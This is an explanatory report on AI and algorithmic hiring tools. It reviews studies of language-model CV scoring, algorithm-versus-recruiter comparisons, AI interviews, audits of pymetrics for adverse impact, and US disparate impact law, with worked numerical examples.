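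Models also varied in how much they preferred their own writing. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own. Pagan and colleagues traced most of these differences to style, such as how readable a letter was and how closely it matched the advertisement. The two free models that applicants could run on their own laptops did worst, so people who don't pay for a better tool are at a slight disadvantage.

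With the worst combination of writing models, about two of the 25 stronger applicants for a job lost their places to weaker ones because of the letter. Xu and colleagues' results would suggest a much larger effect, but they compared AI writing with human writing and changed the CV. Pagan and colleagues compared one AI writer with another and left the CV unchanged, so the scoring models always had the same facts. Applicants who write everything themselves may therefore face a larger penalty than those who pick the wrong AI tool.

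### From model scores to job performance

None of these studies tested a model's judgement of applicants' suitability against their later job performance. Castleman and colleagues note that earlier work on accuracy compared models with human ratings or past hiring decisions. Agreement with either shows that a model judges applicants much as recruiters do, but recruiters' own judgement may be poor.

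Galdin and Silbert's data come closest to testing whether a language model's marks predict job performance, because the model marked proposals that led to real work. Among 8,185 freelancers hired before ChatGPT, the marks explained about 1.3% of the variation in who earned a five-star review, a correlation of about .11. Among 1,659 hired after March 2024, the correlation was approximately zero. The marks measured how well a proposal was tailored to the job, not the freelancer's general suitability, and range restriction probably makes the pre-ChatGPT correlation too low. Even so, the results show how a score can still describe a text after it has stopped predicting the writer's performance.

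A large employer could run the missing test on its own files by having a current model score the CVs of people it hired in 2021, then correlating the scores with their job performance ratings. With 400 hires, the standard error would be about .05, small enough to distinguish a validity of .30 from one of .07. The usual problems with ratings and range restriction would remain. A high correlation also might not hold for today's applicants, because the people hired in 2021 wrote their CVs without a language model's help.

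## Do algorithms choose better than recruiters?

Even if a large employer found that a language model's scores predicted job performance, it wouldn't know whether to trust them over its recruiters. It would also have to measure how well the recruiters predict performance, in a way that is fair to both.

In a fair comparison, the recruiter and the program assess the same applicants, because some pools are easier to rank than others. They also have the same information. If the recruiter watches an interview and the program reads a CV, the comparison mostly measures the value of the interview. Finally, both are judged by an outcome that neither of them produced. Li and colleagues and Cowgill relied mainly on whether applicants passed the company's own interviews, so a model could do well by matching the interviewers' tastes. Each of the studies below also fails to meet at least one of these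 conditions.

### Managers who overrule a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that gave their hiring managers a test score for each applicant. The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm then rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

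Locations adopted the test at different times, which made it possible to compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, or about 14% longer counting only jobs that had already ended. Longer stays matter to these firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

This result shows that managers with a test chose better than managers without one. To find out whether the managers' judgement added anything, Hoffman and colleagues looked at how often managers overruled the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that applicant pool.

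Suppose the haulage firm has five green applicants, four yellow and one red, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The manager chose the yellow over three greens, which makes three exceptions. The maximum would have been 17, from hiring the red and two yellows, so the exception rate is 3/17, or 18%. The average in the study was 22%.

A manager may overrule the test for a good reason, such as an impressive interview, or a bad one, such as a shared hobby. The data don't record the reason, so Hoffman and colleagues inferred it from the results. In their model, a manager values an applicant at

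U = (1 − k)a + kb,

where a is what the applicant is worth to the firm, b is anything else that appeals to the manager, and k is the weight the manager gives it. The manager sees the test result, b and a noisy private signal of a. Both a more accurate signal and a larger k lead to more exceptions, but the accurate signal improves the hires and the larger k makes them worse. If managers overruled the test only because they knew more, those who did so most would make the best hires.

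Managers who overruled the test more often tended to make hires who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate (how often a manager overruled the test) one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a firm whose managers seldom overruled the test (the 10th percentile) would keep its hires about 15% longer than one whose managers often did (the 90th). Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

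Despite these averages, individual exceptions could still have been justified. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed in the job 14% longer than the red one, and yellow applicants stayed 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, which could be due to chance.

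The firms didn't randomly choose which managers could overrule the test, and the data don't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely, but rejected offers could still account for some of the pattern.

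Length of stay is a useful measure here because these managers seldom supervised the people they hired, so they had little influence on it. But it favours the test, which its maker advertised as a way to reduce turnover, and a manager might reasonably accept a shorter stay from a better worker. Hoffman and colleagues also had data on output per hour for 62,427 workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so they don't seem to have been trading length of stay for productivity. However, the test had no clear effect on output per hour either. The study therefore provides good evidence about who stays in simple jobs done alone, but little about who works well.

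### The same interviews, scored twice

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, came closer to a direct comparison. In 2024 they advertised for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and 3,296 people applied. Most were invited to a recorded interview, in which applicants answer five set questions on a website, with up to two minutes for each and no interviewer present.

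A commercial program and four professional recruiters independently scored the 1,019 completed interviews using the same criteria. The program came from a platform used by more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies. The recruiters had more information because they watched or listened to the recordings, while the program used only transcripts.

About a year later, Avery and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for around 80% of the applicants. The table shows how many percentage points higher the chance of each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher. The last column is based on a separate program's scores for the same people's CVs.

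| Outcome a year later | Program's interview score | Recruiters' interview score | CV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 | +5.4 |
| In work, if unemployed when applying | +7.9 | +1.2 | +4.9 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 |

The interview program predicted every outcome better than the recruiters did, and adding the recruiters' scores to the program's did not improve the prediction of who got a new job. But all the predictions were weak. The correlation with getting a new job was about .14 for the program's scores and about .08 for the recruiters'. The gap between program and recruiters was only marginally significant for the first two outcomes. It was clearest for senior titles, but Avery and colleagues had not planned to use that outcome. Some applicants may also have already held a senior title when they applied.

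These outcomes measure career success as recorded on LinkedIn, not performance in the job applied for. Getting a new job usually means another employer made an offer, so the program may have been predicting whom other recruiters would like. Some of those employers may have used the same program, in which case its scores helped produce the outcome.

The program also relies partly on human judgement, because its developer trained it on experts' ratings of interviews. Its advantage may therefore come from applying human standards more consistently. The four recruiters seem to have made up their minds early. Their scores for later answers correlated with their score for the first at more than .80, compared with about .50 for the program. Each further question improved the program's predictions but barely changed the recruiters'. Asking every candidate the same questions is therefore of limited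 use if the recruiter settles on an impression after the first answer. The recruiters' scores also rose during the day and became less predictive. With only four recruiters, though, it is hard to know how typical this is.

The two sets of scores would have produced quite different shortlists. "Minority" here means mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, whom Avery and colleagues describe as under-represented in technology jobs.

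| | Everyone interviewed | Recruiters' top quarter | Program's top quarter | Program's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% | 58% |
| Minority applicants | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

Women's share of the top quarter was about 15 percentage points higher on the program's list than on the recruiters', and minority applicants' share was about 7 points higher. Men's impact ratio on the program's list was about 0.65, well below the four-fifths threshold, while women's on the recruiters' list was 0.84. The program may have corrected the recruiters' bias, but an employer would have to compare how well men and women with the same scores did the job to know which list was more accurate.

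### Applicants who drop out

A program can rank only the people who agree to take part. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so, compared with 68% of those asked to do a live online interview and 40% of those asked to do a recorded one.

Telling applicants that a program would score the recording made no clear difference. Women were five percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. The best-qualified applicants dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else, although Avery and colleagues emphasise that recorded interviews deterred them. Compared with clicking a link, participation fell by 45 points overall and by between 38 and 53 points in the groups with the most education, experience or seniority or the highest CV scores, so the employer loses good applicants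 without losing a larger share of weak ones.

Suppose the haulage firm wants to hire 20 of its 200 applicants. At these rates, 136 would attend a live interview and 80 would record one. The top 20 of 136 average 1.56 standard deviations above the mean on the interview score, and the top 20 of 80 average 1.27. If the people who drop out are typical of the applicants, the recorded interview needs a validity about 23% higher to produce equally good hires. For example, it would need a validity of .52 to match a live structured interview with a validity of .42. The firm might still prefer recordings, since 136 live interviews take a lot of staff time.

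In a separate survey, Avery and colleagues asked 606 people with relevant skills to imagine getting one of the two invitations. Those who imagined a recorded interview thought the employer had invited a larger share of applicants (35%, against 21% for a live interview), which would lower their own chances. They also rated the process less fair.

### When software asks the questions

Newer interview software can hold a conversation with applicants instead of only recording their answers. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters made every hiring decision,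 using the interview and a standardised test, so the experiment compares ways of collecting information and doesn't test whether software chooses better.

The study's 2025 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%. The last two figures are nearly equal, so people who started after AI interviews were about as likely to stay for 30 days as those who started after human interviews. The 2026 version adds that the hires were no less productive. The firm's recruiters therefore seem to have found more acceptable workers in the same pool, rather than just judging the AI's interviews more generously. Jabarian and Henkel think this happened because the AI's interviews followed a more consistent structure and brought out more information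 relevant to hiring.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Even so, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested a longer AI interview for junior technical jobs. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, the platform that sells the interview. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the interview. Some recruiters then drew up shortlists from CVs and a keyword score, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. Hiring managers interviewed the finalists without knowing who had chosen them. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. Because there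 were only 140 finalists, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

In the second experiment, Aka and colleagues made the AI interview part of the application for one job with 34,493 applicants. Finalists chosen this way had a pass rate 20 percentage points higher, but there were only 70 finalists in all, so the difference could be due to chance.

The interview probably helps in part by checking what applicants write on their CVs. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed it had listed a required skill but then got the AI's lowest rating for that skill. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether the applicant had shown any skill. As with the voice agent, people still made the choices, and nobody measured how well the hires did the job.

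The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and 75% of applicants did not complete it. Letting the software respond to their answers was not enough to keep most of them from dropping out.

Aka and colleagues also checked LinkedIn after five months. New jobs appeared on the profiles of 23% of those who had passed the AI interview, 21% of those who had failed it and 16% of those who had never completed it. Passing made little difference, and the researchers think that completing the interview was a sign of how actively someone was looking for work. Avery and colleagues' results therefore call for caution, since a new job on LinkedIn may reflect applicants' search effort more than their ability.

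### Recruiters who follow a biased model

Most employers don't leave the decision entirely to software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The researchers tested whether human reviewers would catch a racially biased model.

The researchers recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data. Each participant got a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Any choice of three qualified candidates therefore favoured either the white pair or the other pair. Participants did this once without advice and three times with recommendations that they believed came from an AI, but whose bias the researchers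 had set. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | – | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
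| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the bias almost exactly when it was moderate, the level Wilson and colleagues had based on tests of real models, and resisted slightly when it was total. The recommendations influenced even people who called them poor. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

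The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake, though Cowgill's professional recruiters also agreed with an algorithm more often when they knew what it had chosen. A more important limit is that the four main candidates were equally good, so following the advice did not mean picking a worse one. The experiment doesn't show that people would reject a clearly stronger applicant on a model's advice.

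Checking hiring decisions one at a time is a weak safeguard against bias. If two candidates are equally good and the model recommends the white one, a reviewer has no reason to object. The bias becomes visible only across hundreds of such decisions, so the employer has to look for it by comparing selection rates between groups.

Human review can still improve rejected applicants' opinion of an employer, even if the reviewer never changes a decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the organisation if a manager had also reviewed the decision.

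A recruiter's review can improve the choices only if the recruiter has information that the model didn't use. A recruiter who phones Morgan and learns that Morgan kept up with the trade during the two years out of work has a good reason to overrule a low score, but rereading the same CV with the score beside it probably doesn't provide one. If recruiters recorded their own ratings before seeing the model's, the two ratings would stay separate, and the employer could later compare both with how the hires performed.

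Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms consider limiting how often managers can overrule a test, particularly the managers who do it most, but warn that this could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones. A firm could identify the good ones by logging each exception and the reason for it, provided it makes enough hires to distinguish skill from luck.

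## What have audits of tools in use found?

An employer can record how often its managers overrule a score, but it seldom knows how the vendor's software produced the score. To find out, it has to rely on what the vendor discloses or on an outside audit.

Raghavan and colleagues read the websites of 18 vendors in 2019 and found that 15 mentioned bias. Seven discussed the legal compliance or adverse impact of their own assessments, and three of these (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) named the four-fifths rule. The websites generally did not make clear whether the vendors had validated their models.

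This emphasis on selection rates has a legal reason. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer has to validate a selection method only if it has an adverse impact. A vendor that removes the adverse impact also removes its clients' legal need for a validity study, although clients who want good staff may still ask for one.

### How vendors remove adverse impact

Some vendors claim that their assessments need no correction because every group gets similar scores. Others train a model and test it against the four-fifths rule. If it fails, they remove or down-weight the features most closely correlated with race or sex, then test it again. The vendor uses data on race and sex to choose which features to change, but the finished model does not use race or sex to score applicants. US law forbids adjusting scores by race, and this method avoids doing so.

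Suppose a vendor scores applicants for dispatch jobs on three uncorrelated features of how they play a game, weighted equally. White applicants average 0.50 standard deviations higher than Black applicants on the first feature and 0.10 higher on each of the other two. The gap in the combined score is then 0.70/√3, or 0.40 standard deviations. If half of white applicants pass, the impact ratio for Black applicants (their pass rate divided by the white pass rate) is 0.69. Dropping the first feature reduces the gap to 0.20/√2, or 0.14 standard deviations, and raises the ratio to 0.89 if half of white applicants still pass.

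The effect of dropping the first feature depends on how well it predicted performance. Suppose the other two each have a validity of .15. If the first has a validity of .25, dropping it lowers the model's validity from .32 to .21. If its validity is only .05, dropping it raises the model's validity slightly, from .20 to .21. HireVue and pymetrics both say that removing such features can greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy. That is plausible when a model has many weak features, but "accuracy" here means agreement with the label, which may be biased.

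The impact ratio also depends on who takes the test. Raghavan and colleagues point out that results may differ between recent graduates applying for sales jobs in Michigan and high school dropouts applying for warehouse stocking jobs in New York.

### An audit of one vendor's code

Outsiders have examined pymetrics more closely than any other vendor. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said, "we proactively debias each of our algorithms". Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues had already tested that claim in 2020 by reading the company's code, as they report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

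To build a model for a job, pymetrics asks the client to choose at least 50 employees who do the job well. These employees play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A program then learns to tell their play from that of other people in the pymetrics database. The model therefore learns how the chosen employees differ from people in general, which may not be how good employees differ from poor ones.

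Before using a model, pymetrics tests it on more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group and sex. The model must meet the four-fifths rule whether the top 50% or the top 30% of scores pass.

The auditors found that the code carried out this test correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They tried to get a biased model past the test by feeding in manipulated employee data, and failed. The software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the test, but a second data scientist had to review every model against a checklist of more than 100 questions.

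The audit was not fully independent. pymetrics funded it through a grant paid to Northeastern University before the auditors delivered their findings, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The bigger limitation was that the auditors did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or how the models treated real applicants once in use. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* looked at early audits of hiring tools and concluded that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

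A model can pass a bias test on past players and still fail the same test on real applicants. If white players in the test group score an average of 0.15 standard deviations higher than Black players, and half of the white players pass, the impact ratio (the Black pass rate divided by the white pass rate) is 0.88. If the gap among applicants for a particular job is 0.45 standard deviations, and half of the white applicants pass, the ratio is 0.65.

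### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real applicants. It used pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the results.

The models recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position. Bommasani and colleagues count the rest as rejected, though they didn't see employers' final decisions. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so they think hiring managers were unlikely to look at people the model had not recommended.

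The researchers tested each position separately, because US guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job. A position counted as having adverse impact against a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates was statistically significant. With hundreds of positions, some differences would appear significant by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

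| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 136 positions would have adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 82. Among occupations with more than a handful of positions, the problem was most common in computing and mathematical jobs (16.7% of positions) and least common in sales (3.1%). Adverse impact by gender was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

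Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by some of the same researchers, mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants.

### Why pooling hides the gaps

The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. To see how this can happen, suppose the same vendor screens applicants for the haulage firm's dispatch job and for an analyst's job at a bank.

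| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 435 of 750 (58%) | 171 of 300 (57%) | 0.98 |
| Analyst | 150 of 250 (60%) | 39 of 100 (39%) | 0.65 |
| Both together | 585 of 1,000 (58.5%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.90 |

A quarter of the Black applicants applied to the bank, where the model recommended them at about two-thirds of the rate for white applicants. The pooled figures look acceptable because the other three-quarters applied for a dispatch job, whose model recommended the two groups at almost the same rate. If that model had favoured Black applicants, the pooled gap could have disappeared.

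Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither position. Suppose the model for one job recommends 70% of each group and the model for another recommends 35%. If 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled rates are 63% and 49%, a ratio of 0.78. The vendor would fail the four-fifths test even though neither employer has treated the groups differently.

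Testing each position separately avoids both errors, but each position needs enough applicants. With few applicants, even a large gap can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Adverse impact is therefore easier to detect in positions with many applicants, which may partly explain why the 10.6% of positions where it was found account for 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let vendors merge data from different positions and employers.

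### How large the gaps were

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact against them. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the group recommended most often for each position, they would have recommended 11,513 more of those applications, an average gap of 29 percentage points. An impact ratio of 0.8 cannot produce a gap of more than 20 points, so many of these applications must have gone to positions with ratios well below 0.8. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figure is 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or 25 points.

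If scores are normally distributed, these gaps can be converted to d and compared with those of other selection methods. Pass rates of 65% and 36% imply a d of about 0.74, close to the 0.79 that Sackett and colleagues found for cognitive tests. The pooled rates for Black and white applicants imply a d of only 0.15, smaller than the 0.23 for structured interviews. On average, pymetrics models therefore seem to have produced smaller racial gaps than most conventional tests, but in some jobs the gap was about as large as that of a cognitive test. The comparison is rough because Sackett's figures are for the United States, whereas pymetrics had applicants around the world.

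Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published their own analysis of selection rates and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Across 52 models, the ratio of Black to white selection rates averaged 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. But if the ratios were normally distributed, about one model in ten would fall below the guidelines' threshold of 0.8, which is close to the 10.6% that Bommasani and colleagues found. The two analyses therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest.

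Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed three of the researchers about possible causes. One of them, Sarah Bana, guessed that behaviour in the games works as a proxy for race. One game measures how much risk players will take by having them pop balloons, and someone living near the poverty line may have good reasons to be cautious. Bana also suspected that the employees used to train the models were not very diverse, but said the study had no causal evidence.

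A calculation shows how a workforce that lacks diversity could have this effect. Suppose 60% of white players and 40% of other players take a certain risk in a game, and the risk is unrelated to the job. If 80% of the chosen employees are white, on average 56% of them will take the risk. If 40% of the comparison group is white, the figure for that group is 48%. The model may therefore treat risk-taking as a mark of a good employee. But with only 50 employees, the 56% estimate has a standard error of about seven points, so chance could easily produce or hide a difference of this size.

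### What the data leave out

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. This would distort the results if the people who withheld their race did unusually well or badly. But employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, and the company told its 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players answered the survey, so much of the missing information probably comes from employers that did not allow the question. In that case, whole positions are missing from the analysis, which distorts the ratios for the remaining positions less than individual applicants withholding their race would.

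16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country. US law may therefore not have applied to many of the positions, although the gaps would matter to applicants anywhere.

The data end in 2022, the year another company acquired pymetrics. General reports in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (2026) that Harver, another of the 18 vendors in the 2019 survey, now owns pymetrics. The figures may not describe the models in use today, and they don't cover CV screening or language models.

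The study also does not measure job performance. It can show that a model recommended Black applicants much less often, but not whether the model chose good workers or whether another model could have chosen equally good ones with a smaller gap. Bana advises employers to check who their tool screens out for each position, and to let a random sample of applicants past the first stage to see how they do. The haulage firm would then have outcomes for people it would otherwise have rejected.

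### Rejection by every employer

About 534,000 people in the pymetrics data applied for more than one position. The company kept each applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who applied to four of its clients in that time had the same results scored each time, usually by different models. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, which would give an applicant an identical score at each, but few applicants applied to employers that shared a model.

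Bommasani and colleagues wanted to know whether this led to the same people failing everywhere. They compared the share of people whom the models rejected for every position with the share they would expect if the decisions were independent. If an applicant applies for k positions and position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, the chance of rejection by all of them under independence is

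(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ).

For example, an applicant to three positions that reject 50%, 40% and 30% of applicants has a 6% chance of failing all three.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the decisions had been independent and every position had rejected the average 41.8% of its applicants, that figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. That is only about 21 people, but independent decisions would produce that many only if the positions rejected an average of about 73% of applicants.

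The excess over independence could come from the models repeating a mistake or from accurate judgement, since any two employers who can recognise a weak applicant will tend to reject the same people. Suppose half of applicants are strong and pass each employer's screening 80% of the time, while the other half are weak and pass 36% of the time. Even if each employer decides separately, 8.5% of people who apply for four jobs will fail all four, which is close to the 10% in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on applicants' quality, so they could not separate the two explanations.

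They also applied their method to the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which sent invented CVs to large employers, and found that the rejections closely matched what would be expected if employers decided independently. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had to treat similar CVs with different addresses as one applicant, and some of the employers used algorithms too. More importantly, the experiment's designers tried to make the CVs equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants for employers to agree on rejecting. Real applicants vary much more, and human recruiters might reject the same ones repeatedly.

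For a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score a random sample of past applicants on 495 models, and got results for 939 people. No one failed every model, but the least successful person was recommended by only 52 of them, or 11%. Someone with that record who applied for ten positions, each with a randomly chosen model, would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing all ten.

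People don't choose jobs at random, so the researchers also simulated applications to models that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually faced. It took 25 applications for the share of people whom no model recommended to fall below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent. A recommendation usually only gets an application to a recruiter, so getting a job would take still more applications.

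Repeated rejection is a problem for applicants even if every model meets the four-fifths rule and every employer is happy with its hires. If the haulage firm wrongly rejects Morgan, Morgan can apply elsewhere, but if five other firms use similar models on the same game results, they may reject Morgan because of the same error.

### The same CV, scored twice

Some tools give the same applicant different scores. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. For each of two roles, technologist and legal officer, investigators created ten identical job advertisements and ten identical candidates, and had each candidate apply to a different advertisement.

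Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. Both platforms also scored a CV written by ChatGPT higher than the human-written one, even though the ChatGPT version did not name the candidate's employers or university. The investigators had generated it from the language of the job description, so its higher scores may reflect matching phrases. The test used too few CVs to show how often inconsistent scores change real decisions. Manatal describes its AI features as a beta version.

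In an earlier audit, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, Rhea and colleagues (2022) examined software that predicts applicants' personalities and found that scores could change when the same CV was submitted in a different file format. Employers testing such a tool also need to vary details irrelevant to the job, because submitting the same file twice might produce the same score and miss the problem.

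Suppose a tool's scores for the same CV vary around their average with a standard deviation of five points. If Ellis would average 78 and Morgan 74 over many attempts, a single score for each would put Morgan ahead 29% of the time. Scoring each CV four times and using the average would reduce that to 13%. Averaging would not remove errors caused by file format or by the tool's preference for ChatGPT's wording, because they would affect all four scores.

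## How does US discrimination law treat a selection tool?

Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions, but that alone would not make an employer or vendor liable. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, allows two kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the applicant argues that the employer intentionally treated people differently because of a protected trait. In a disparate impact claim, the employer's motives don't matter. The applicant argues that a neutral practice, such as a test, causes adverse impact and that the job does not justify it.

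An employer can commit disparate treatment without hostility. In City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), the city's water department made women pay about 15% more than men into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this broke the law even though the average was accurate, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than many men. The same reasoning applies to statistical discrimination in hiring. A program that lowers an applicant's score because of the average for her sex treats her differently because of sex, even if doing so makes the prediction more accurate.

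Intent is harder to prove when a program uses only proxies for group membership. If the haulage firm tells its developer to mark down employment gaps in order to reject women, that is disparate treatment. If the model's training produced the penalty for gaps and nobody thought about women, a rejected applicant would have to rely on disparate impact.

### The cases that made the law

The disparate impact doctrine began with Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Duke Power had kept Black workers at a North Carolina plant in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company began requiring new hires in the other departments to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees without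 diplomas, hired before the rule, were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company, holding that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

Albemarle Paper v. Moody (1975) concerned the label, meaning the measure of job performance used to validate a test. A paper mill used general ability tests and hired a psychologist to validate them shortly before the trial. Supervisors compared employees two at a time and picked the one who did a better job, and the psychologist correlated these rankings with test scores. The Court rejected the study because nobody knew what the supervisors had meant by a better job, the employees were mostly experienced white workers in senior posts, and the required pair of tests predicted the rankings in only two of ten groups of jobs. The Court added that applicants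 can defeat even a job-related test by showing that another method would serve the employer as well with less adverse impact.

Two later cases extended the rule. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates. The Court held that the final result did not excuse the exam's disparate impact, so an employer cannot defend a screening tool by pointing to the balance of its hires. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank (1988), the Court held that supervisors' unguided judgement can also have a disparate impact. The law therefore covers an unstructured interview as well as a computer program.

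Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, after a 1989 decision had made disparate impact claims harder to win. Once an applicant proves that a hiring practice has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Act also allowed victims of intentional discrimination to win up to $300,000 per person in compensatory and punitive damages. Someone who wins on disparate impact can get back pay and a court order, but not those damages.

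In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the two theories conflicted. New Haven gave 118 firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54, and all ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were white. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued and won, five to four. The majority held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost a disparate impact case. A large gap in pass rates was not enough, because the exams might have been job-related.

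### A CV-ranking tool in three steps

Suppose the haulage firm hires in the United States, and its CV-ranking tool screens 1,000 white and 400 Black applicants for dispatch jobs in one year. The alternative in the table becomes relevant at the last step.

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio | Correlation with supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 300 (30.0%) | 80 (20.0%) | 0.67 | .20 |
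| Alternative | 284 (28.4%) | 96 (24.0%) | 0.85 | .19 |

A rejected applicant starts by identifying the practice and showing that it causes adverse impact. The current tool fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap in pass rates is 3.8 standard errors. Courts usually doubt that a gap of more than two or three standard errors is due to chance. With a tenth as many applicants and the same pass rates, the gap would be 1.2 standard errors, and the claim could fail at this first step.

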